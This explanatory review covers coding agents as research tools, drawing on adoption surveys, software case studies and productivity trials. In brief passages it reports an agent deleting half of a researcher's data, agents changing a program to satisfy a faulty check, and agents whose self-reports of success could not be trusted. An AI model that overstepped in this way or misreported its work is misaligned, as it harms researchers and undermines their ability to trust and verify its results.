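# Coding agents as research tools: how they change scientific work and when to trust them

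## What is a coding agent, and how does it differ from earlier research software?

A coding agent is a computer program that writes code, runs it, reads the result and revises the code with little supervision. It combines a large language model with a harness. The model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it can only produce text on its own. The harness is the software around the model that gives it files, tools, permissions and standing instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Programmers were the first to use coding agents. Since 2025, economists, political scientists and biologists have also used them to clean data, estimate statistical models and rewrite research programs. This makes code easier to produce and shifts researchers' effort towards checking it.

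### The loop

The programmer Willison defines coding agents as systems in which a model writes code and tools then run or test that code in a loop. To find out how a rise in the minimum wage affects employment, for example, a researcher puts the data in a folder, starts the agent there, types the question, points to the files and perhaps names a research design. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) describe this workflow in *Inference After Coding Agents* and tried it on the survey of 410 fast-food restaurants that the economists David Card and Alan Krueger published in 1994. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania had not. Interviewers asked restaurants in both states about their staff shortly before the rise and again at the end of the year.

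The harness first assembles one long message containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, any notes about the project, and the researcher's question. It sends this message to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. The model replies with text in a fixed format that names a tool and how to use it, for instance a command to print the column names of the data file. The harness runs that command on the researcher's computer, adds the output to the message, and sends everything back. Given the column names, the model might next propose a count of the missing entries, then a regression. If the regression fails because of a misspelled column, the harness sends back the error message too, and the model's next reply normally contains a corrected command.

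The cycle ends when the model sends a reply that contains no tool call, which the researcher reads as the answer. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a complex task can take dozens of tool calls, and the software sets no limit on rounds or spending unless the user adds one. Gunsilius and colleagues reran their restaurant task about 3,000 times on random subsets of the data, and the logged steps followed a fairly regular order. In 94% of the runs, the agent inspected the data within the first tenth of its steps. In 97.9%, it ran some analysis before saving any script, and in nearly a quarter, it changed the final script after it had begun writing the report.

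*Agentic Coding from First Principles* (2025), a guide for scientists by the Seattle cancer research centre Fred Hutch, explains that the model keeps no memory between queries, so the harness has to resend the record of the session each time. That record has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can consider at once. Claude Code's window held 200,000 tokens (words or word fragments) when the guide came out, and the guide's sample session had used two thirds of it. Near the limit, the harness replaces the record with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may then be lost. For example, if a researcher said at the start that managers should not count as employees, the agent might later count them.

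Rules that need to apply in every session belong in an instruction file, a text file that the harness loads when a session starts. Claude Code looks for one named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The Fred Hutch guide compares it to the document a new project member would want on the first day. The file needs to be kept up to date, though. In the experiments in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents that encountered an outdated line recovered and fixed the software bug they were working on in 130 of 133 cases. However, an outdated command for running the project's tests could mislead them, because it ran no tests and the result looked like a pass.

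A software test is a small program that runs code on an input with a known answer and reports a failure if the output differs. For example, if a part-time worker counts as half, a test can check that the code counts ten full-time and six part-time workers as thirteen. Tests give the loop a stopping point outside the model. Anthropic notes in its glossary that without a check to run, only the agent determines when the work is finished. This is a larger problem in data analysis than in ordinary programming. No test can establish which restaurants belong in the sample, and an agent may well stop because its code runs and its table looks reasonable.

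The harness also controls which commands run without the user's approval. Claude Code can ask before every file edit and command, or restrict the agent to reading and planning. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in a mode where a separate model screens most actions in the user's place. The user can interrupt at any point. Still, an agent can run almost anything its user could run from the command line. Messing, a social scientist who co-wrote the early 2026 Brookings commentary *The train has left the station*, asked an agent to clean up some code and data files and found that it had deleted half of the data, which Messing later recovered. Claude Code takes snapshots before it edits files, but these do not reliably undo changes made by shell commands, so it is sensible to keep a separate copy of the raw data.

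### What the researcher did not specify

The request in the restaurant experiment was more precise than many, but it still left much for the agent to decide. It specified a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in employment in New Jersey with the change in Pennsylvania over the same months. It also invited the agent to explore several defensible analyses and lead with the most statistically compelling one.

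The agent must first decide how to handle missing values and which restaurants to include. Six of the 410 restaurants had closed permanently by the second survey, and the data list their employment as zero. Five others had refused the second interview or were shut for reasons such as renovation, and their entries are blank. An agent that keeps every restaurant with complete counts, including the permanent closures, works with 391 restaurants, while one that keeps only those that answered the second survey works with 385. The smaller sample leaves out closures, which are one way a higher wage could destroy jobs. Card and Krueger's main regression used a third sample, the 357 restaurants with both employment and starting wages on record in both surveys.

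The outcome also needs a definition, because "employment" could mean total headcount, full-time workers only, or full-time equivalents, with or without managers. GPT-6-Luna, the OpenAI model in this experiment, chose full-time equivalents without managers. It controlled for the restaurant chain (Burger King, KFC, Roy Rogers or Wendy's) but not for whether the parent company owned the restaurant, which Card and Krueger had included. It chose an ordinary least-squares regression on the change in each restaurant's employment, with standard errors that allow the scatter of the data to differ between restaurants.

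The agent reported that the wage rise had added 2.97 employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. Card and Krueger had found 2.30, with a p-value of 0.055. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect and the analysis had been fixed in advance. Many fields call a result significant when that probability is at most 0.05, so only the agent's result would count as significant, even though the two analyses were similar and used the same survey. The agent also chose its analysis after looking at the data, so the analysis was not fixed in advance and the definition does not strictly apply to its p-value.

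Methodologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom, meaning the defensible decisions an analyst can make between a question and a result. They long predate AI, and any competent economist would have had to make them here, but an agent can now settle all of them in one sitting, in code that the researcher may never read. The political scientist Pepinsky, in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, found that Claude Code follows whatever statistical model the user names and guesses if the user names none. Its guesses are usually correct, but that is a weak guarantee when several different answers would be correct.

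Some of the choices left to an agent are so small that nobody would think to give instructions about them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repeat a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy, in some conditions without the original code. One of the study's surveys used the number 999,996 to mark people who did not answer the question about household income. If an agent treats this as an ordinary number, all of those people appear to have very large incomes. Neither the original article nor its supplement explained how to handle this value, how to sort two different sets of education codes into three categories, what to do about self-employment for people outside the labour force, or which country to use as the baseline. The original code settled all four questions, but agents without it had to infer the answers,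 and their interpretations changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome.

### Statistics packages, chatbots and "AI scientists"

A statistics package such as Stata, R or SPSS makes none of these choices unless its user accepts a default. The user writes a command for a particular regression on a particular sample, and the package computes it. Its output is repeatable because the same commands on the same data call for the same arithmetic. Stata's *Integrated version control* says that a script from 1985 will still run today and give the same results. EJ Data Editor's *STATA Versioning* (2024), which draws on experience checking authors' code for a journal, describes a case that contradicts this vendor's claim. Methods that use random numbers also need a fixed starting value, or seed, to give the same results. In both cases, a researcher can find and record why the results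 differ.

An agent's model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can lead to different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still return different answers when the model is set to always take the most probable token, which should remove the variation. The agent's loop then magnifies small differences. If one run begins by tabulating the closed restaurants and another begins with a regression, the model has different text to work from in each run, and the later commands diverge.

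Agents vary in how much their analyses change from run to run. Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex the same prompt and data twenty times each. Claude Code produced between 14 and 107 estimates per run and Codex between 2 and 58, although the effects they found stayed broadly in line with those of human research teams. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna analyze survey data about immigration and welfare. They reran one request twenty times on the full dataset, and 13 of the runs led with the same analysis as the first. On the restaurant data, where each rerun used a random subset of 150 restaurants, Luna returned to its original analysis in about 9% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in about 90%. Because the data also changed, these two figures do not show the effect of chance alone, but they suggest that some models are far more consistent than others.

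The final calculation can still be repeated once the agent has saved its script. The script is ordinary code, so a colleague can run it without any AI and should get the same numbers. Rerunning the prompt might not give the same numbers, and a researcher who keeps only the prompt has no record of the method.

A chatbot may use the same language model as an agent, but it only returns code as text. The researcher copies the code into R, runs it, and pastes any error back into the conversation. An agent's harness does these steps automatically. Working by hand is slower, but it keeps a person involved between each command and its result. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) tested six models on 40 statistical tasks. A chatbot that only wrote code succeeded 84% of the time, against 97% for an agent that could run and revise its code and decide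 when to stop. Letting the chatbot revise its script achieved most of the gain, so the advantage seems to come mainly from the second attempt rather than from deciding when the work is done.

Systems at the other end aim to conduct a whole study. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys these "AI scientists", which search for an idea, write the code, run the experiments, analyze the results and draft the manuscript. They have predecessors from before language models. The Robot Scientist of 2004 formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and interpreted the results, and it logged its hypotheses in a form that others could audit. The clearest difference in the minimum-wage example is that a person chose the question and will decide what to publish. The two categories still overlap, because Ding and colleagues count a system as an autonomous research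 agent if it selects its own next action in even one stage of research, and a coding agent working on the restaurant data meets that definition. The same software can assist with a study or attempt to write the whole article, depending on how much the user asks of it. Starting with only a dataset and a codebook, Pepinsky could get a draft article from Claude Code in ten minutes, with statistics that were probably right and an interpretation that was likely wrong.

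### From 2023 to late 2026

Coding agents first appeared around 2023, when projects such as Open Interpreter connected language models to a user's own computer. They drew on ReAct, a technique from the same period that has a model alternate between reasoning and acting. They became widely used only after Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. That August, *AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2025) described a progression from chatbots to reasoning models to autonomous agents, and gave economists with no programming experience step-by-step instructions for building agents.

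Interest among academics rose steeply around the end of 2025. Fred Hutch's *Agentic Coding For Scientists* began that October as a single blog post answering scientists' questions and had grown to six posts by June 2026. Pepinsky, writing in January 2026, called Claude Code a likely game-changer for social science, having first heard of it only the month before. The Brookings commentators reported that within one month they had used agents to turn a bare-bones statistical method into a documented R package in just over a day and, in under an hour, to produce a twenty-page report on how companies responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These are enthusiasts' accounts of their own projects, and they are better evidence of speed than of correctness. Spending has also increased. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that annualized spending on AI coding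 applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

The models inside the harnesses changed just as quickly. By November 2026 Gunsilius and colleagues were working with GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and used both to review the restaurant analyses that the weaker GPT-6-Luna had produced. The reviewers judged 99.5% of them methodologically sound. In an earlier study with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a different task of similar difficulty, the figure was 86%. AI models judged the analyses in both studies, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the other signs that gross methodological errors have become rare. The analyses that passed still differed in how they measured employment and which controls they used.

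## Who hands research work to agents, and what do they hand over?

In a spring 2026 survey, 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used a coding agent, and by October the share had reached 40%. They mostly use agents to write and run analysis code. Researchers who build scientific software have gone further and had agents rewrite entire programs. These researchers then mostly decide what the new program must do and check that it does it.

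### Adoption

Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in late February and March 2026 for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research at some point, and 20% were agent users, defined as people who used a command-line tool such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor more than once a week. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first includes anyone who had once asked a chatbot for help, while the second excludes people who ran an agent only monthly or only through a desktop app.

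The team recruited respondents by email for a study of AI and research workflows, and offered them access to Claude Max, a paid Anthropic plan. Anthropic expects that the people who replied use AI more, and are more optimistic about it, than those who didn't. But the offer may also have missed some committed agent users, because a free account is worth less to someone who already pays for one. The respondents resembled an earlier group that had received a more generic invitation, but those people had also chosen to answer. The survey is probably better for comparing groups of researchers than for estimating the exact share of all researchers who use agents. The offer may also have inflated the lead of Claude Code, which 86% of agent users reported using, compared with 31% for Codex.

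Adoption was highest in economics (39%) and political science (25%), and between 4% and 6% in public health, education and communication. Economists, political scientists and sociologists each made up about a fifth of the respondents, and a different mix of disciplines would have changed the overall figure considerably.

Junior researchers used agents most. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them every week, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Anthropic suggests this is because junior researchers work more directly with code and data and face more pressure to publish. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents. People with typically male names used agents at more than twice the rate of people with typically female names. This gender gap persisted within disciplines and career stages, and it was slightly larger among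 those who had already tried AI for research, so a reluctance to try AI does not fully explain it.

The 40% figure for October comes from a later stage of the same project, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). Between the two stages, the team ran a randomized trial that gave 400 researchers who did not yet use agents free access to Claude Code, which could have contributed to the rise. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, also found rapid growth. The number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. These data cover all occupations, so they are limited evidence about scientists in particular.

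Yang's *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* uses a different method and gives a much lower number. Among scientists whose profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code, are linked to ORCID, a registry of researchers, about 2.1% used Claude Code in February 2026. Economists and social scientists were again the heaviest users, at up to 3.4%, while mathematicians and environmental scientists were at about 1.4%. Yang's estimate covers all of science but only one product, and it presumably misses anyone whose use leaves no trace on GitHub, such as an economist who runs an agent on confidential data and never posts the code. For scientists as a whole, the true share in early 2026 was probably between 2% and 20%. Yang also found more use among senior scientists than among those three to ten years past their first publication, whereas tenured professors in the survey lagged behind.

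### What researchers delegate

Writing code for quantitative analysis was the most common use of AI in the survey. Among agent users, 97% had AI do this, compared with 77% of respondents who used AI without agents. Editing prose came next, followed by advice on methods and background on earlier research. Only a third of all AI users had used it to draft prose.

Projects collected by Harvard Physics illustrate the range of research work people give to agents. Scott Cunningham and Caitlin Myers used Claude Code to gather and process data for a study of how the distance to abortion clinics affects marriages in Texas. Chris Blattman of the University of Chicago used it for four to six hours to catalogue 630,000 files, free 480 gigabytes of storage and write a guide for new lab members. The physicist Matt Schwartz divided a particle physics calculation into 102 tasks and ran them over 270 Claude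 Code sessions. These are selected success stories, so they don't show how common such uses are.

Three AI companies have analyzed records of how scientists use their products, which avoids relying on scientists' memories. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) is the most informative about agents because it reports Claude Code separately. It covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. A language model labelled each session with a field and a task, so that the researchers could count the labels without extracting anyone's hypotheses or unpublished results. They then compared the number of sessions for each activity with an estimate of the share of research time that scientists spend on it.

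| Activity | Share of research time (estimated) | Share of Claude sessions (Chat and Cowork) | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

These figures appear in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) and Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Nearly half of the Claude Code sessions were data analysis, while Chat and Cowork users divided their sessions more evenly between analysis and writing. Few sessions in either group were for developing ideas or gathering data, even though the 528 scientists in an accompanying survey ranked these two activities as most important for research results. One reason is that gathering data often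 involves physical work. Another, EconoTimes reports, is that scientists may develop ideas during sessions that the model labelled as something else.

The Claude Code column is the best available evidence of what scientists delegate to agents, but it has gaps. It covers only personal plans and leaves out automated runs without user interaction, the most autonomous kind of use. It also counts sessions, so a single question counts as much as a day's work. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the sessions, while humanities scholars and social scientists other than economists used Claude Code relatively little. The labels are also imperfect. On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, the labeling model identified the correct field in 83% of cases and the correct specific task in 69%. According to Park's summary, restricting the sample to confident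 labels barely changed the broad patterns.

Drafting a manuscript was the most common single task in Claude Code, at 11.1% of sessions, yet most AI users in the survey of social scientists had never drafted prose with AI. The survey counted people and the later Claude Code study counted sessions, so a minority who draft often could account for both results. The two studies also covered different disciplines, about half a year apart.

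OpenAI's study, *Science at the Frontier*, mainly concerns conversations. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics in the natural sciences, engineering, mathematics and computer science, all on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists followed up on the output of about a third of requests, for example to have it clarified, checked or revised. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request called for more expertise.

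That is a rare measurement of how closely scientists supervise AI, though it misses checks made outside the conversation, such as rerunning a calculation by hand. It also can't be applied to coding agents, because pasting an error message back into a chatbot counts as a follow-up, while an agent makes the same correction without the user. Fewer follow-ups with an agent could mean that the work needed less attention or that the user wasn't checking it.

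Google's study is the broadest but provides the least information about agents. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) filtered 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models to isolate the scientific ones. The interactions came from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google's search engine and the interface that other programs use to call the models. Agents use that interface, but so do many other kinds of software. The team also surveyed over 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used some form of AI every day. Respondents used specialized models, such as protein structure predictors, about as much as coding assistants. They also reported having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spending substantial time verifying AI output.

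### From writing code to checking it

Eight scientific software projects, mostly in computational biology, show in more detail how this extra checking arises. OpenAI published a field report on them in July 2026, *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues asked each team to describe its goal, tests and results, and what people had contributed. Li and Ho, who coordinated the report, work at OpenAI, while most of the other contributors work at universities, research institutes and other companies. The coordinators checked the accounts for consistency but did not rerun every benchmark, so the numbers below are the teams' own. They also collected the projects after the work was done, which favours projects that succeeded.

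Most of the teams replaced or sped up an existing program, so they could test the new version against the original's output. MHCflurry, for example, predicts which protein fragments cells will display to the immune system's T cells, and researchers use it to choose targets for cancer vaccines. Its neural networks depended on an ageing version of the software library TensorFlow. The developers wanted to move them to PyTorch, which has become more popular, without changing the predictions.

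Between late January and mid-March 2026, Claude Code and Codex took turns writing and reviewing code to move MHCflurry to a different neural network library, changing nearly 10,000 lines across about 130 files. The new version had to load the published networks unchanged and reproduce the old predictions within a very small tolerance for 315 combinations of protein fragments and immune gene variants. Because both versions used the same trained networks, variation from retraining could not be confused with coding errors. The main difficulty was that networks that looked identical gave slightly different numbers, for instance because the two libraries treat the edges of an input differently by default. One of the developers had tried the same migration with older AI models in early 2025 and had given up after a week, having moved one component. This time the new version passed the test, and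 the developers released it as MHCflurry 2.2.0.

The second project, rustar-aligner, replaces STAR, a program that finds where in the genome short stretches of sequenced RNA came from. Many laboratories depend on STAR, which has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, but its active development appears to have stopped. The team wanted a version in Rust, a newer programming language, that accepts the same commands and gives nearly the same output. People chose the architecture, the libraries and the testing method, and Claude Code wrote the program from scratch.

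To test it, the team ran both programs on 10,000 reads from yeast and compared the position of each read and four other output fields. STAR sometimes picks at random between equally good positions, so the team set those cases aside. The programs then agreed on 99.815% of reads in one sequencing format and 99.883% in another. But the team found further errors when it ran the new program inside nf-core/rnaseq, a widely used pipeline for RNA data. One error added 33 to the quality scores, which doubled the reported average. Another dropped information that a later program in the pipeline needs to estimate gene activity, which made those estimates worse. The agreement of over 99.8% applied only to the fields the team had compared, on a small sample from an organism with a small genome.

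Philip Ewels first wrote the nf-core/rnaseq workflow in 2016. It runs fifteen separate quality-control tools, each of which reads through the same large files. Ewels had agents combine all fifteen into one program, RustQC, that reads the data once. The acceptance test ran the pipeline with the original tools and again with RustQC, then compared every value, column, header and filename. Ewels relied on this comparison instead of reviewing the code line by line.

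On a human dataset of 186 million reads, the running times of the fifteen original tools add up to 15 hours 34 minutes, while RustQC took 14 minutes 54 seconds and produced numerically equivalent output. A laboratory could shorten the wait by running several of the original tools at once, but the slowest alone took about 9 hours 45 minutes, so RustQC would still be much faster.

HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing data, was the exception, with almost no human involvement. Ho asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to make it faster. The model removed repeated calculations, unnecessary copying and many small writes to disk, and it built its own benchmarks and checks. After a second pass with GPT-5.6, the running time across four test workloads had fallen by 30.97%, and the output was still byte-for-byte identical. The lack of supervision is less surprising because the changes were small and local,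 and a computer can check whether two files are identical without any knowledge of genetics.

In the other seven projects, people concentrated on building and improving the tests. The agents had made code easy to produce, but code that runs and gives plausible output can still be wrong, and the teams found that they couldn't rely on an agent's own report of success. Someone therefore had to decide which differences from the old program were acceptable. A difference is harmless if it comes from a random choice between two equally good positions in the genome. But one agent wrote "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than", which changed the results only occasionally and was nearly invisible in the output. Telling such cases apart requires knowing both the program and what scientists do with its results.

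The amount of human work depended on how much of the agents' work could be checked against an existing program. GPT-5.2 translated part of bayesm, a package of Bayesian statistical models, with less than five hours of an engineer's time, because the team could compare each function with the original. Agents then added new methods to the package, for which the existing output did not determine every design choice. The first version of one method gave predictions that correlated at 0.991 with those of an earlier implementation, but it was slow and used one fixed constant where the original adjusts to each coefficient. The team behind kuva, a new plotting library, had no older program to compare with. Numerical tests covered part of the work, but people still inspected more than 900 rendered plots by eye.

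Tests can also contain mistakes. HelixForge inserts known mutations into real sequencing data so researchers can evaluate programs that detect mutations. One of its early checks raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data. The agents changed the main program in response, although the fault was in the check.

The last part of a project often took the longest because the first working version handles the common cases and leaves the rare ones. The rustar-aligner agents stalled at around 90% agreement with STAR. Several remaining bugs overlapped, so fixing one made the test results worse, and the agents undid the fix. The team got past this by accepting temporarily worse results and letting the agents add diagnostic output to STAR. The agents could then follow individual reads through both programs to the point where they diverged. For RustQC, the initial work took days, and matching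 the original output took another month. Many of its rare cases appeared only in datasets of realistic size.

Some of the reported gains were also smaller on real data. An agent's changes to hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes, cut its running time by 25.1% on synthetic data but by 14.7% on human data. The accounts of how people spent their time are less precise than these benchmarks because they rely largely on the contributors' own judgement rather than on records kept during the work.

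OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an interest in how readers interpret these cases. Its own summary, *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), says agents free researchers to focus on scientific questions. The case studies support a narrower claim, that researchers spent less time writing code and much of their effort checking it. The summary also attributes five projects to Codex alone and three to Codex combined with Claude Code, whereas the rustar-aligner team reports using Claude Code throughout. OpenAI employees carried out or co-wrote three of the eight projects, including HI.SIM, the only one of the eight that needed almost no supervision. Still, the report includes many details that are unflattering to agents, and contributors from outside the company describe the same shift from writing code to checking it.

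### Several days of unattended work

Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing* summarizes Siddharth Mishra-Sharma's account of testing whether an agent could work with little supervision on a much larger task than HI.SIM. Mishra-Sharma, an Anthropic researcher who previously worked in astrophysics, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a Boltzmann solver over several days. This cosmology program takes assumptions about the universe, such as how much matter it contains, and calculates the patterns astronomers should see in the radiation left over from its early history. Established solvers such as CLASS already exist. The new version was also meant to calculate how its predictions change with each assumption, which helps researchers find the assumptions that best fit their data.

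In a solver of this kind, each stage feeds into the next, so a small early error can distort everything after it. Mishra-Sharma therefore recommends having one agent work through the stages in order, with helper agents where needed, rather than many agents working in parallel. The work far exceeds a single context window, so the recommended setup includes a running record in CHANGELOG.md as well as the instructions in CLAUDE.md. A new session can then continue where the last one stopped.

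The agent could compare its results with those of CLASS, the older program that served as the reference, and see whether a change had brought them closer. Mishra-Sharma also advises having the agent run the tests before it saves each new version of the code, and save a version after every meaningful piece of work, so that a person can follow the progress and go back if necessary. The agent runs on a computing cluster, and a person checks in from time to time. Because models sometimes stop before they have finished, a simple loop can prompt the agent to continue until it meets a stated criterion.

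The finished solver agreed with CLASS to within one percent on several outputs, but the tests had gaps, and the agent made mistakes that a specialist might have spotted sooner. Under some conditions the solver still doesn't match CLASS closely enough, and Mishra-Sharma calls it "not production-grade". A loop that runs until the tests pass can leave errors that the tests don't catch, so a cosmologist would have to compare the two programs across the full range of conditions where the new one will be used.

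## Do agents make researchers more productive?

Coding agents help researchers start more projects, but nobody has shown that the agents help them finish more papers. In the most direct test, a randomized trial, social scientists who received Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects over six months than a control group, but did not submit or post more papers. Studies of programmers show a similar gap between how much code people write and how much work they complete.

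### The trial with 400 social scientists

Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Starting in March 2026, it gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code, and it surveyed them and a control group over six months. Ambitious researchers and good programmers probably adopt agents sooner, and would probably publish more even without them. Random assignment spreads these people about evenly across the two groups, so a later difference in output should come from the offer of the tool.

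The offer of Claude Code changed how researchers worked, though less than one might expect. Of those who received it, 39% used AI for robustness checks, which repeat an analysis under different assumptions to see whether the result holds, compared with 28% of the control group. The figures were 34% and 25% for cleaning data, and 42% and 35% for analysis.

So for each of these tasks, most people with free access to an agent still didn't use AI, while at least a quarter of the control group did, presumably through chatbots or agents they had found on their own. The trial therefore measures the effect of giving an agent for two months to researchers who can already use a chatbot, rather than the difference between working with an agent and working without AI. Regular agent use among the social scientists Anthropic surveyed also doubled during the trial, and any control participants who also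 started using agents regularly would have made the two groups more alike. For these reasons, the effect on someone who switches to an agent could be larger than 14%.

The effect could also be smaller. Participants knew which group they were in, and a new project usually leaves no public record, so the count depends on what researchers choose to call a project. Someone with a new tool might count a quick exploration they would otherwise have forgotten. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Its economics team published the findings, and it donated the accounts, according to an MIT notice that appears to have recruited for the trial. But the company reported the lack of additional papers as prominently as the additional projects, which makes selective reporting less of a worry.

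In the survey that Anthropic ran before the trial, agent users had started about a quarter of a project more than other researchers over six months, or roughly 10% more. This implies that a typical respondent starts about two and a half projects in six months, so a 14% increase is only about one extra project for every three researchers. Working papers, the drafts that researchers post before a journal accepts them, are rarer. The same survey implies about two thirds of a working paper per person in six months.

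With so few papers per person, a trial of this size could easily miss a real increase. Suppose the control group also had 400 members, as the even split in the MIT notice suggests, and that papers appear at random at the usual rate. Even if the agent had no effect, the number of working papers would often differ between the groups by 10% or more, and by over 17% in about one trial in twenty. For projects, which are more common, that threshold is about 9%. A true increase of 14% could therefore be clear in projects but not in papers. This calculation is rough. Real output varies more from person to person than it assumes, although adjusting for each participant's earlier output would make the comparison more precise. The trial would probably have detected a doubling of papers, but it could have missed a rise as large as the one in projects.

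### Why early adopters look more productive

Paper output looks much better in the survey taken before the trial. Agent users had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than non-users in the same discipline and career stage. They had also applied for more grants. But they had not submitted more papers to journals or resubmitted revised papers any faster.

Agents probably did not produce most of the 75%. Claude Code became a popular topic in late December 2025, about two months before the survey, but the count of working papers went back to around September. Many respondents had probably posted some of those papers, and done most of the work on the others, before they used an agent regularly.

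Self-selection could produce the same pattern even if agents had no effect. An economist with three nearly finished drafts and a large dataset has more reason to try an agent than a colleague between projects. If both are assistant professors, adjusting for discipline and career stage doesn't remove this difference, and drafts that were already underway are counted as an effect of the agent. Anthropic itself warns that early adopters may have been more productive to begin with.

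The trial removes this problem. In it, the lead in new projects remains, but the lead in working papers disappears. This suggests that agents encourage people to start projects, and that the survey's difference in working papers came largely from the kind of person who adopts early. Heavier use might also explain part of that difference, because the agent users in the survey had chosen to work with an agent every week, while the trial counts everyone who received the offer, including people who used it little.

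Anthropic also tracked about 250 early adopters during the trial. They produced more research than nonadopters, and a language model rated their work higher in quality. Self-selection could explain both results.

### Estimated and measured time savings

Researchers are more confident that AI helps. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. That would be about a sixth of a 45-hour week. The estimate covers all kinds of AI, including chatbots and specialized scientific models. Google, which sells AI, led the study.

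Scientists find it hard to estimate accurately how much time AI saves them, because they have to imagine how long a week's work would have taken without it. It is easy to remember a script that appeared in two minutes and forget the hour spent the next day finding out why it had dropped some of the data. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as a tenth robustness check. Counting the hours that check would have taken without AI as time saved inflates the estimate, since the scientist would never have spent them.

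People can misjudge whether AI makes them faster. In early 2025 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) of 2% to 39%. Yet the developers thought AI was speeding them up, according to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a commentary on the experiment. The 19% figure is out of date, because the models and harnesses of early 2025 were far weaker than today's.

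Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment, but developers had become unwilling to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most makes it look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. And developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

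The results shifted toward a speedup, as expected, but were inconclusive. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first study, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how large.

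Anthropic avoided the problem with tasks by assigning people instead, so nobody could set aside the work that suited AI best. Its participants also had not yet adopted agents, which made it easier to find people willing to do without one. But the participants were therefore researchers who came to agents relatively late, so the results could understate the benefit to enthusiasts, whom METR had trouble keeping in its experiment.

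METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make an AI training script run faster, and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The better model alone produced this large gain, but on a task where participants could see after each attempt whether the script had become faster. Researchers rarely get such quick and clear feedback on whether an argument is sound or a sample is appropriate.

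### More code, but how much more finished work?

Experiments on small, well-defined tasks have exaggerated the benefits of AI before. GitHub's researchers had 95 developers build a simple web server and found that those using the company's Copilot assistant finished 55% faster. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review, this became the most repeated productivity figure in the field. A larger experiment with developers doing their ordinary work at three organizations found roughly half the gain. Both experiments tested assistants that suggest code while a person types, but agents also raise the question of whether faster coding leads to more finished work.

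The best evidence on agents is the Harvard working paper by Chen and Stratton (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. It uses records of about 300 million work events, including code changes, project tickets and calendar entries, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI at different times, often because legal approval or a pilot took longer at some than at others. This let Chen and Stratton compare changes in output at firms that had just adopted agents with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. The comparison is fair if output would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups.

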